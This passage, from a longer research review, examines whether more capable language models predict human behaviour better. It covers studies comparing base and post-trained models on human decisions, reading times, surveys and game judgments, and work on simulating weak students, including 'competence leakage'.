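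When the models had seen enough of the series, their probabilities came close to the correct ones. Their loss fell roughly as a power law in the length of the series, so each doubling of the length cut the loss by about the same fraction. After learning to predict what people write, these models could evidently still predict a purely mathematical process.

They may have done it without working out any rule. *Context parroting* (2025) describes a simple method that searches a series for the earlier stretch most like the latest one, then copies whatever came next. It forecast systems of this kind better than leading foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on broad collections of data. A good score therefore does not prove that a model has learned the physics.

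A model could also improve steadily with a longer series without learning the rule. If the toy series has produced 100 numbers between 0 and 1, the one closest to the current number is typically about 0.005 away. The rule stretches that gap by at most 3.9 times, so copying the number that followed typically gives an error of 0.02 or less. With 1,000 earlier numbers, the typical error is ten times smaller, so the error from copying also falls as a power law. The results on the noisy series are harder to explain by copying, since one copied number does not give a spread of probabilities. But a model could get the spread by combining many similar moments from the past, still without using the rule.

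Copying what followed the most similar past day would not work for the global atmosphere, because close matches are too rare. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an older estimate that this method would need about 10³⁰ years of records. Learned weather models work with several decades of records, so they must be doing more than copying.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also generalise well and still miss the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the paths of orbiting planets, and it learned to predict them accurately. They asked whether it had also learned something like Newton's law of gravity, which explains these orbits with a force proportional to the product of two bodies' masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

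The test examines how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new information. If the orbit network had organised what it had learned around Newton's law, a few examples of the forces on planets should have been enough for it to predict other forces correctly. But when a program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's force predictions, the result was a nonsensical law of gravity.

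Astronomers, too, could use Kepler's ellipses to predict where Mars would be decades before Newton explained why, and the lack of an explanation didn't make the predictions worse. But Newton's law also covers tides and falling apples, where an ellipse doesn't help. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their test also did better when adapted to new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules. janus's claim is only about prediction, so the orbit network satisfies it, but the network's accuracy doesn't show that it could predict the path of a planet pushed off course by a rocket.

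### Writing about the weather

When a language model continues a news story about the weather, it is predicting a person's choices as well as the weather. Suppose that storms occur on 2% of days, and that a newspaper prints a weather story on 90% of stormy days and 5% of other days. About 27% of its weather stories will then be about storms. A model that predicts the newspaper well should therefore assign a 27% chance that a given weather story is about a storm, while a forecaster with no other information should assign a 2% chance of a storm on a given day. For a weather forecast, measurements would be a better prompt than the opening of a news story.

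The writers have goals even though the weather doesn't, which raises the question of whether a predictor has to treat the writers as agents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly.

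We can describe almost anything in the language of the intentional stance. Dennett's example is a lectern, which we could say wants to stay where it is. The description is useless because we already knew that the lectern would stay put. Describing people this way, however, lets us make predictions that we could not practically make otherwise.

Weak agents fit this scheme less neatly than expert ones. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downwards as the evidence requires. The student who adds the numerators and denominators of fractions separately is still easy to predict this way, since he acts sensibly on a false belief about arithmetic. But no belief or desire explains a slip caused by tiredness. In an earlier paper, *Intentional Systems*, Dennett held that we can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance. A statistical predictor can also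 learn how often such slips happen without explaining any of them.

Robert Nozick, another philosopher, raised an objection to Dennett. If Martians were intelligent enough to predict everything people do by tracking particles, they would no more need to think of us as agents than an engineer needs to think a thermostat has beliefs. Whether we are agents would then seem to depend only on how clever the observer is, and not be a fact about us.

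Dennett accepted that the Martians could predict in this way, but argued that they would miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have placed the order with countless other movements and sounds, and the market would have responded in the same way. All of these would have been orders for 500 shares, and a description in terms of particles leaves that out.

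Using the pattern also takes far less computation, which matters to any predictor without a Martian's computing power. Dennett imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what happens next after they overhear a woman on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating the path of everything involved, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away.

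## Do better language models predict people better?

As language models have improved, they have matched people less closely on several measures. People forget things, lack knowledge and often choose badly, so these results seem to count directly against janus's claim. The strength of this evidence depends on what developers trained each model to predict and whether that is what researchers measured.

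### Words that readers did not expect

People read a word faster when they can predict it. Researchers time people as they read, either by tracking their eyes or by having them press a key for each new word, and then test how well a language model's probabilities account for the times. In early studies, models that predicted text more accurately also explained reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) shows that this relationship has reversed. On two collections of texts, one of stories and articles and the other of newspaper editorials, more accurate models fit reading times better up to a point, after which the fit declined.

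They blame the models' memory. One of their examples is a sentence that begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" and ends with "Tupelo". Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 90%, and a reader who half remembers the fact would give it 5%. The word's surprisal is then 0.15 bits under the model (−log₂ 0.90) and 4.3 bits for the reader. The model's figure therefore implies that she will read quickly past a word that actually slows her down.

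A child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Models predict names like Tupelo much better than readers do, and the gap is wider for larger models. Training a model on some biology and physics text improved its fit to readers who knew those subjects, but too much made the fit worse. Models also retain more of the earlier text than people do, and limiting a model to the last few words made its probabilities fit reading times better.

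All these models learned to predict the word an author wrote, and the newer ones do that better, but the experiments measured how long other people took to read it. The author knew where Elvis was born, so a model that gave "Tupelo" a low probability to match a reader who didn't would predict the text worse.

A direct way to test janus's claim would be to have the model predict readers' answers. Psychologists already collect suitable data by having people fill in the next word of an unfinished sentence. The model could forecast what percentage of them would write "Tupelo", and it would help to know both the right answer and how many people don't know it.

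### Games that nobody had played

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people and models judge 121 board games, most of them newly invented variants of noughts and crosses. In one, players need five in a row on a 10 × 10 board, but the first player can't win with a diagonal. Over 450 people, about 20 for each game and question, estimated how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was, without playing the games. For 78 of the games, the researchers could also estimate the result of perfect play.

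R² measures fit as the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for. Among OpenAI's models, R² against perfect play was 0.38 for GPT-4, 0.50 for o1, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. People's R² was 0.62. The models' fit to people's judgments also rose from GPT-4 to o3, but it fell with GPT-5.

People get much right about these games, so a model that only became better at finding the correct answer would first move closer to people's answers, then move away from them as it became more accurate than people. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give good answers, and the prompt asked about the games, not about how a novice would answer. It repeated the human participants' instructions, which told them to assume that both players play "reasonably".

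When Collins and colleagues replaced "reasonably" with "optimally" in the instruction, o3 came about as close to perfect play as GPT-5, while GPT-5's fit to perfect play hardly improved. Apparently GPT-5, unlike o3, had already taken "reasonable" play to mean nearly perfect play. They conclude that GPT-5 struggles to give human-like answers. That is a fair criticism of how it interprets an instruction, but asking it to forecast novices' answers might have produced a different result. The decline is also based on a comparison of only two models.

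An older result is harder to explain this way. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* that the chatbots of the time consistently predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. But all of those models had gone through post-training, which turned them into assistants, so the study could not show whether that training or greater capability caused the error.

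### The same decisions, before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with the post-trained model made from it separates these two causes. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 such pairs from 23 model families, using 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller recommends a product 20 times, not always honestly, and a buyer decides each time whether to trust the recommendation. In the negotiation game, the players haggle over a price. The other two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, were played for ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do.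 In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The opponents were language models or strategies derived from one, though the participants didn't know this for certain.

The researchers gave each model the rules and everything that had happened up to a decision. They compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject", and calculated how well these correlated with what people did.

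A pair of models counted for a type of game only if each model gave the possible answers at least 80% of its probability in total and at least one model's correlation reached 0.3. That left 235 comparisons, and the base model predicted people better in 213 of them. The table also includes two kinds of decision that people made only once, with no history of play.

| Type of decision | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
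|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In repeated games, base models still led by 380 to 100 with no pairs excluded. They also led by about five to one when both models received identical prompts, whether in plain text or in the chat format that suits post-trained models. In bargaining and negotiation, Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a participant had decided. Base models then won 105 comparisons and lost 3, so the post-trained models did not do worse only because they interpreted the prompt as a request for their own choice.

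The post-trained models did better on one-shot games and lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, when there was no history, but worse from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the models' bias towards how people ought to behave. Human raters prefer answers that are fair, cooperative and sensible. People making a single choice often behave roughly that way, but over several rounds they bluff, retaliate and hold grudges.

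The reversal for lotteries is better supported than the one for one-shot games. In the games, the correlations listed for individual models are close to zero for both kinds of model, and none is above 0.16. The post-trained models may therefore have won most of those comparisons while predicting almost nothing.

### Did larger base models predict people better?

The base models' lead over the post-trained models grew with size. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. The gap could have grown because the base models improved or because the post-trained models got worse. The table below therefore gives Shapira and colleagues' correlations for individual models: the smallest and largest Llama 3 base models, and two from the Qwen2.5 family.

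| Type of decision | Llama 3, 1 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Lotteries | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Persuasion | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Bargaining | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Negotiation | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The larger base models predicted people much better than the smaller ones in two kinds of decision, about equally well in persuasion and bargaining for Llama, and worse in the remaining cases. In bargaining, the gap between the Qwen2.5 base and post-trained models grew from 0.15 to 0.30 with size, even though the base model's correlation fell. The post-trained model's correlation fell further, from 0.23 to −0.07, so the larger version tended to assign a slightly higher probability to acceptance when people refused.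 A growing advantage for base models is therefore not evidence that larger base models predict people better.

The bargaining and negotiation results are the most direct evidence in these studies that a more capable predictor can be worse at predicting people, but they are erratic. Among the Qwen2.5 base models, the bargaining correlation was 0.41 at 7 billion parameters, 0.13 at 14 billion and 0.33 at 32 billion.

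One possible cause, which nobody has tested, is that each prompt ended with a fragment of computer code for the model to complete with the player's choice. The code might have led a larger model to predict what a program would choose, much as random opening moves led Karvonen's chess model to predict the moves of a weak player.

### Asking for percentages

Shapira and colleagues took each model's forecasts from its next-token probabilities. This method may understate how well post-trained models can predict people, because these models can also give forecasts in words.

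*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 59 survey questions about economics that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. In the first approach, the model repeatedly answered as an interviewee, and another model sorted its replies into the survey's four options. In the second, the model stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The researchers tested both approaches for the public as a whole and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

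Each error below is the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to match the real survey. A forecast of 25% for every option has an error of 27.1%.

| Model | Answering as people, base (%) | Answering as people, post-trained (%) | Stating percentages, base (%) | Stating percentages, post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
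| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

Post-trained models were much worse than base models at answering as people, mainly because their answers varied too little. They also exaggerated the differences between the six groups by about a factor of two, while base models understated them by about 30%. But the two larger post-trained models were better than their base models at stating the percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable post-trained model, had an error of only 14.2%.

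Stated forecasts also improved with size for both kinds of model, but simulating people's answers did not. The stated percentages are more direct evidence of whether better models predict people better, because the simulated interviews are rollouts, and a model can forecast well but produce poor rollouts.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, found the same improvement with size. It tested 45 models on 20 sets of human data, including moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and factual questions that people often get wrong. It used token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for post-trained models, which it found more accurate than those models' token probabilities. On its scale, a score of 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability, and 100 is a perfect match.

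Scores generally rose with the number of parameters, for both base and post-trained models. Their correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam covering many subjects, was 0.94. But the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Post-training helped on questions where most people agree and hurt on questions where opinion is divided, so Hu and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Shapira and colleagues, even though post-trained models did best overall.

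Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, found no benefit from model size. They gave 12 post-trained models descriptions of individual people, had them fill in questionnaires or make choices about online privacy, and compared the results with those of 15 earlier studies. The models' average scores on 30 tests ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. GPT-4.1 came last with 50.4, about 10 points below the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini. Li and colleagues suggest that greater capability may make it harder to imitate the rough rules people use to make such decisions, a problem that also arises with simulated students.

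The study had these models simulate people, which is the ability that post-training damages most. Some of the scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that exaggerates how people react can outscore one that predicts them accurately. Eleven of the tests check whether a change in circumstances, such as a more casual-looking website, makes people behave differently. The formula gives a simulation 50 points if the change has no effect, and more points the larger the effect in the right direction, even if it is larger than in the original study.

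### Training a model on people's choices

Developers can also train a language model to predict people directly, as Maia's developers did for chess. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter base model of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. They trained it to predict only the participants' choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants better than models that psychologists built for the individual experiments.

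*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) repeated this with 14 base models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters, which shows the effect of size. We can convert the average log loss it reports into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the choice a person made. Before the extra training, this probability was 48% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 52% for one with 14 billion. Afterwards it was 59% and 60%.

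Training on human choices therefore helped far more than size did, and it removed most of the larger model's lead. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models are close to the limit of how predictable people are in these experiments. Maia-3 may have reached a similar limit with the weakest chess players.

The larger models kept their advantage on 18 experiments unlike those in the training data. On these experiments, a tenfold increase in size lowered the log loss by 0.15 bits for Qwen3 and 0.25 bits for Llama 3, nearly as much as before the extra training. In all of these comparisons, larger models predicted people at least as well on average as smaller ones. A small model can learn how people behave in familiar experiments, but a larger one better predicts how they will behave in a new one.

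Some critics suspected that such models ignore the experiment and just extrapolate from a person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing the details of what participants saw and the feedback they got with generic placeholders. The models lost about three quarters of what they had gained from training, so they had been using those details. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the claim that Centaur's success makes it a candidate for a theory of how the mind works. That criticism, if right, would not make Centaur's forecasts less accurate.

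### Why would a better model fit people worse?

Of the possible causes, a change in the training objective has the best support. Shapira and colleagues compared models of the same size made by the same company, so post-training was the main difference within each pair. They also point to a formula for the result of a common kind of post-training, which rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. If training fully succeeds, the new probability of an answer x is proportional to

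π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the base model's probability, r(x) is the reward for the answer, and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose people accept a certain kind of offer 60% of the time and the base model predicts this correctly. If "accept" earns one point more than "reject" and β is 0.5, post-training multiplies the odds of acceptance by e², or about 7.4. The forecast rises to 92%, and the average log loss rises from 0.97 to 1.51 bits. But if people accepted 92% of the time and the base model predicted 60%, the same change would correct the forecast. Post-training can therefore improve predictions of lottery choices and worsen predictions of bargaining without the model learning or forgetting anything about people. Jacob and colleagues' chess search makes a similar trade-off, and a small push towards better moves improved its forecasts.

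Reasoning towards the correct answer is a plausible cause in the board-game study, but the evidence that it is a general cause is weak. Models that reasoned before answering generally matched people's judgments of the games better than models that didn't, presumably because people were also trying to work out the answer. In the other studies, extra reasoning made little difference. When given room to reason, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 on *SimBench*, and GPT-5's fell from 60.0 to 59.1 on the privacy tests. A model that has worked out the right answer still has to estimate how many people will get it wrong, and more work on the problem doesn't provide that estimate.

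When forecasting people directly, larger base models did better than smaller ones on lotteries, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, *SimBench* and the psychology experiments, but worse in some of the bargaining and negotiation games. These results are mostly evidence against the idea that capability itself makes models worse at predicting people.

Larger models are also better at imitating a bias that is described to them. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models play a court hearing evidence from old London criminal trials. They gave the models equations for several kinds of biased judgment. In one, the court moves only part of the way from its earlier belief to the one that Bayes' rule supports. If it starts at 50% and the evidence justifies 90%, a court that moves halfway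 ends at 70%. Large models could follow such rules approximately from the prompt alone, while small ones failed. By default the models stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule, so a user who wants a biased court has to describe the bias. The experiment did not test whether models can tell which bias a real person has.

We don't know whether any of this holds for the most capable models. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that the leading companies do not release their base models, so outside researchers can test only the post-trained versions.

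## Can a chatbot convincingly act less able than it is?

People also use the post-trained models that companies release to simulate weak students. Trainee teachers can practise on a simulated pupil before teaching real ones. Test designers can use simulated pupils to estimate how hard a question is, since trying it on real pupils is expensive. Companies that build AI tutors want simulated pupils for testing the tutors, and sometimes for training them. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of such tutors, warns that a tutor trained on one simulated pupil can learn shortcuts that work only on that simulation.

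Suppose a pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column. For 52 − 37, he takes 2 from 7 and 3 from 5 and answers 25 instead of 15. For 84 − 29, he answers 65 instead of 55. But he gets 68 − 25 right because it requires no borrowing. A chatbot told only to "be weak at subtraction" might answer 14 for 52 − 37, get 68 − 25 wrong, or give the right answers and explain how to borrow.

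A convincing simulation must match the pupil's error rate and make his particular errors on the same questions. The errors must also be consistent with one another. A teacher can work out the pupil's method from the answers 25, 65 and 43 but not from 14, 55 and 41, though each set contains two wrong answers. Researchers have often skipped such checks. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review of work from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half the studies of simulated learners reported no formal validation.

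### Too accurate to be human

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, used language models to simulate the participants in four classic experiments. In three of them, the largest model they tried reproduced the human result. The fourth tested the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's middle guess to be close to the truth even when most individual guesses are not. One question asked for the melting point of aluminium. A 2023 revision added newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of the people they simulated gave exactly the right answer, 660 °C.

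Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion". They suspected that post-training caused it, because the older models did not show it, but the newer models also differed in other ways. The prompts identified each person only by a title and surname, such as "Ms. Olson", which does not indicate what she knows about metals. Still, few people picked at random know the figure, so a good predictor would have spread its guesses widely.

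They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to get to the moon. The girl remembers that the moon is 238,900 miles away, divides by 60 miles per hour, and converts the resulting 3,982 hours into 166 days.

Specifying an age in the prompt doesn't stop a chatbot from scoring too high. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. They told the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might not always be right. The real pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly, and the models between 96% and 99%. Random guessing got 38% right, but the spread of its scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

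A model's accuracy is easy to lower, but its errors may not fall on the questions that pupils find hard. Balog and Bakken changed right answers to wrong ones at random until the simulated pupils' average score matched the real pupils'. The correlation between how hard each question was for the simulated pupils and for the real ones was near zero, compared with 0.90 between two halves of the real pupils.

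Limiting the model's memory worked better. The model first noted up to four facts from the text, then answered the questions without seeing the text again. For Llama 3.3 70B, this reduced the gap in accuracy from 28 percentage points to 4, but the correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.30. In another version, the model saw the question first and noted two relevant facts. The correlation rose to 0.46, the highest in the study, but accuracy was still 24 points too high.

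Even 0.46 is only slightly better than random guessing, which scored 0.41. Guessing scored that high because it succeeds more often on true-or-false questions than on questions with several boxes to tick, which the pupils also found harder. The models may therefore have learned little about which passages confuse children.

### Leaks in conversation

A more detailed description of the pupil helps, but the model can still reveal its own knowledge. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied conversations between teachers and simulated pupils. One pupil, Raphael, has the subtraction habit described above, so he thinks 325 − 74 is 351. His prompt spells out the faulty method and says he does not learn to borrow even if the teacher shows him.

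Raphael, a simulated pupil, is meant to make the mistake of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. When a teacher asked him how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, he gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 his method produces. In another conversation, he explained his mistake without being asked, although the teacher was supposed to practise diagnosing it. Xu and colleagues use the term "competence leakage" for cases where a simulated weak agent shows knowledge or skill that belongs to the model and not to the person portrayed.

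Researchers analysed 130 conversations in which human raters had found at least one departure from the pupil's profile. In the subtraction lessons, two thirds of the departures showed too much knowledge of the subject. Another 12% showed too much insight into the pupil's own mistakes, or learning that should not have happened. Since every conversation in the sample contained a departure, these figures don't measure how common such departures are.

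Xu and colleagues then replayed situations in which GPT-5.3-chat had leaked. In the subtraction lessons, it leaked again 62% of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 70% to 90% of the time when also given the preceding conversation. A simulated pupil that passes a test of single questions may therefore still leak during a lesson.

More capable models generally broke the profile less often, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.3-chat because the test consisted of cases it had already failed. This finding also seems to conflict with the Norwegian results, where the stronger models scored slightly further above the children. The prompts may explain the difference. Raphael's profile specifies what to get wrong, and a more capable model is better at following detailed instructions, whereas a model asked to play "a typical 10-year-old" has to work out what such a child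 would get wrong. More reasoning did not help, and in conversation GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more when set to reason at length.

### Switching off a skill

Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) tried to control exactly what a simulated student doesn't know. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, they gave Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o lists of maths skills to keep or suppress. A simulated fourth-grader might know measurement and algebra but not fractions. Four skills for grade 4 and three for grade 5 gave 24 combinations, and the models answered 100 multiple-choice questions for each.

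Neither instructions nor examples worked much on their own. With only one of them, the root-mean-square gap between the intended accuracy (100% for a kept skill, 0% for a missing one) and the actual accuracy was 46 to 59 points. A model that got half the questions right on every skill would have a gap of 50. Using both reduced the gap to 8 points in grade 4 and 12 in grade 5. Claude separated the skills best. Its accuracy on missing skills in grade 4 fell to 7.6% of its normal level, while accuracy on the others stayed nearly normal.

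A prompt can thus control which skills a model displays, but the simulated students don't answer like real ones. Each question had four options, so a student who knew nothing about fractions would get about 25% right by guessing. When fractions were a missing skill for a grade 4 student, Claude got 0% of the fraction questions right. To be wrong every time, a model has to know the right answer and avoid it. This earns a good score on the benchmark because the target for a missing skill is 0%, and the choice of wrong option doesn't affect the score.

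Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove knowledge from the model itself. They used machine unlearning, which is further training that aims to make a model lose something it has learned. They trained Mistral 7B, a small post-trained model, to prefer plausible wrong answers to questions about Python programming. The unaltered model correctly answered about 85% of other questions on the same topics. Accuracy fell to about 75% when they used a tenth of the questions for unlearning, and below 50% when they used four tenths.

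Some of the resulting mistakes were coherent. For example, Python can link a new error message to the one that caused it, and the altered model wrote that this feature was meant to hide the original error from attackers. After a simulated coach corrected the model and the researchers trained it on the correction, it gave the right explanation.

Song and colleagues say that unlearning produces more novice-like students than prompting does, but they compared the altered model only with the original and list a comparison with prompting as future work. They didn't compare it with real novices either, so we know that the model got worse at Python but not that it came to resemble a beginner.

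### Predicting a student instead of playing one

In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict what a particular student would do next, instead of asking it to act as a student. The method involves no further training and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. The model, Qwen3.5-397B, first describes the student in the third person, based on the student's earlier answers. For each new question, it predicts whether the student will make a mistake, and at which step. A program turns this prediction into rules for the answer, such as "make one error at this step", and the model writes an answer that follows them.

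In one question, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and walks back at 15. The average speed is 12 metres per minute, because the 600 metres take 50 minutes. The system predicted that the student would average the two speeds, so it answered 12.5. The real student did get the question wrong. With each of the three role-playing prompts, the same model gave the correct answer, 12. As in the fractions example, knowing the correct method helps in predicting the mistake.

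The table shows results for students who took the science section of Brazil's national school exam, divided into thirds by their real scores.

| Students | Real accuracy (%) | Role-playing prompts (%) | HACHIMI-II (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 22 | 78–83 | 15 |
| Middle third | 39 | 80–83 | 39 |
| Strongest third | 61 | 82–83 | 68 |

The role-playing prompts produced nearly the same simulated student every time, even though one of them included the student's history. The model knowing too much can explain why the simulated student was sometimes too strong, but not why it was sometimes too weak. On maths questions for Chinese third-graders, the simulated student got about 50% right, while the real pupils got 83%.

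Describing a weak student was not enough to make the model answer like one. When Jiang and colleagues kept the description but skipped the step of predicting how the student would handle each question, average accuracy on the Brazilian exam rose from 38%, close to the real average of 39%, to 80%.

HACHIMI-II is much better at matching a student's overall level than at predicting which questions the student will get wrong. On the Brazilian exam, its results matched the real student's, right or wrong, 63% of the time. Assuming every answer was wrong would have matched 61% of the time. For the Chinese pupils, its results matched 75% of the time, less than the 83% from assuming every answer was right.

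In real tutoring conversations, models prompted to role-play the student made no error on 82% to 93% of the turns where the real student had made one. HACHIMI-II made an error on 52% of these turns in one collection and 76% in another. But its published scores imply that it also made errors on about 44% of the turns in the second collection where the student had made none.

### Training on students' own answers

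Another approach is to train a model on records of what students did. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B, a small post-trained model, on the pooled records of many students. For each of 60 individuals, they then trained a separate copy of the resulting model on that person's records. They compared these copies with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which they prompted with information about the student.

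| What the score measures (0–100) | Simpler baseline | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess moves matched, 30 players | 45.4 (Maia-2) | 21.6 | 23.2 | 51.5 |
| Match to errors in English essays, 15 learners | 51.3 (Qwen3 4B) | 47.2 | 51.4 | 56.2 |
| Maths answers matched, 15 students | 49.2 (Qwen3 4B) | 51.2 | 61.2 | 63.8 |

In chess, Maia-2 matched almost twice as many of the players' moves as GPT-5.4, although Maia-2 had only the players' ratings and GPT-5.4 had their recent history. Competence leakage may not fully explain the gap, because in the earlier comparison of chess models, GPT-3.5 predicted moves better than Maia-2 by continuing the record of a game. The two tests used different games, but the contrast suggests that GPT-5.4's poor result was partly due to how the prompt presented the task. In maths, GPT-5.4 came close to the trained simulators.

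Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulated student corrected a mistake after reading a tutor's explanation. In chess, their simulators switched to the best move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. They treat a higher figure as better, but it is doubtful evidence of realism because a language model wrote the chess and maths explanations afterwards, so no real student had responded to them. A simulated weak player that finds the best move after nine out of ten explanations may reflect the kind of leakage that Xu and colleagues found in Raphael.

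Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used a stricter test. They checked whether a simulated student made the same error as the real student at the same point in an online maths tutoring conversation. GPT-4.1 reproduced 2% of errors when told only to act as a student. Small Llama models trained on other students' conversations reproduced 5% to 8%. Even when GPT-4.1 was given a summary of the conversation it was simulating, which revealed the student's errors in advance, it reproduced only 19% of them.

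Writing a believable mistake is easier than predicting which mistake a particular student will make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and Mohammadi (2026) had experts compare real and generated programming errors without knowing which were which, and found them functionally indistinguishable. Generated errors may therefore be good enough for debugging exercises, but they could still mislead a test designer who needs to know how many students will make each error.

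### Four causes and their remedies

Post-training is a likely cause because it rewards correct answers, and base models predicted people's decisions better than post-trained ones in most of the repeated games described earlier. The evidence about students is less direct, since none of these studies compared a base model with its post-trained version. Training on students' records addresses this cause most directly, because it rewards the model for giving a wrong answer wherever the student gave one. HACHIMI-II works around it by asking what the student will say, so "25" can be the correct answer to a question about 52 − 37.

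Simulated students may be so alike because the prompt contains too little information about the learner, but that doesn't explain why they are nearly perfect. The basic Norwegian prompt contained one question and nothing about the pupil's other answers. An ideal predictor with only that information would still have answered correctly about 69% of the time, though its simulated pupils' scores would have been too similar. The remedy is to supply earlier answers, a profile or worked examples, but Raphael's leaks and GPT-4.1's 19% show that even a very informative prompt may not be enough.

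Scarce data mainly makes individual habits harder to predict. In the English-writing records that Yang and colleagues used, the typical learner had written only three essays, so they pooled the data first. Predicting a well-understood error takes less data. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a library of known misconceptions written as procedures that a computer can run. A program could apply Raphael's method to any subtraction and pass the result to the chatbot, which would only have to put it into a pupil's words. This works only if someone has already described the error. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that every simulation should start from an explicit account of what the learner knows, how the errors are structured and whether teaching changes them.

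The fourth possible cause of leakage is that a model cannot set its knowledge aside. Unlearning addresses this by removing knowledge, and the memory limit does so by withholding the text. But HACHIMI-II produced much weaker students from a model whose knowledge was intact, and Maia-2 predicts beginners' blunders while retaining much of the information needed to avoid them. Having the knowledge is therefore not enough to cause leakage. Removing it can also make the model worse at predicting the many answers a weak student gets right.

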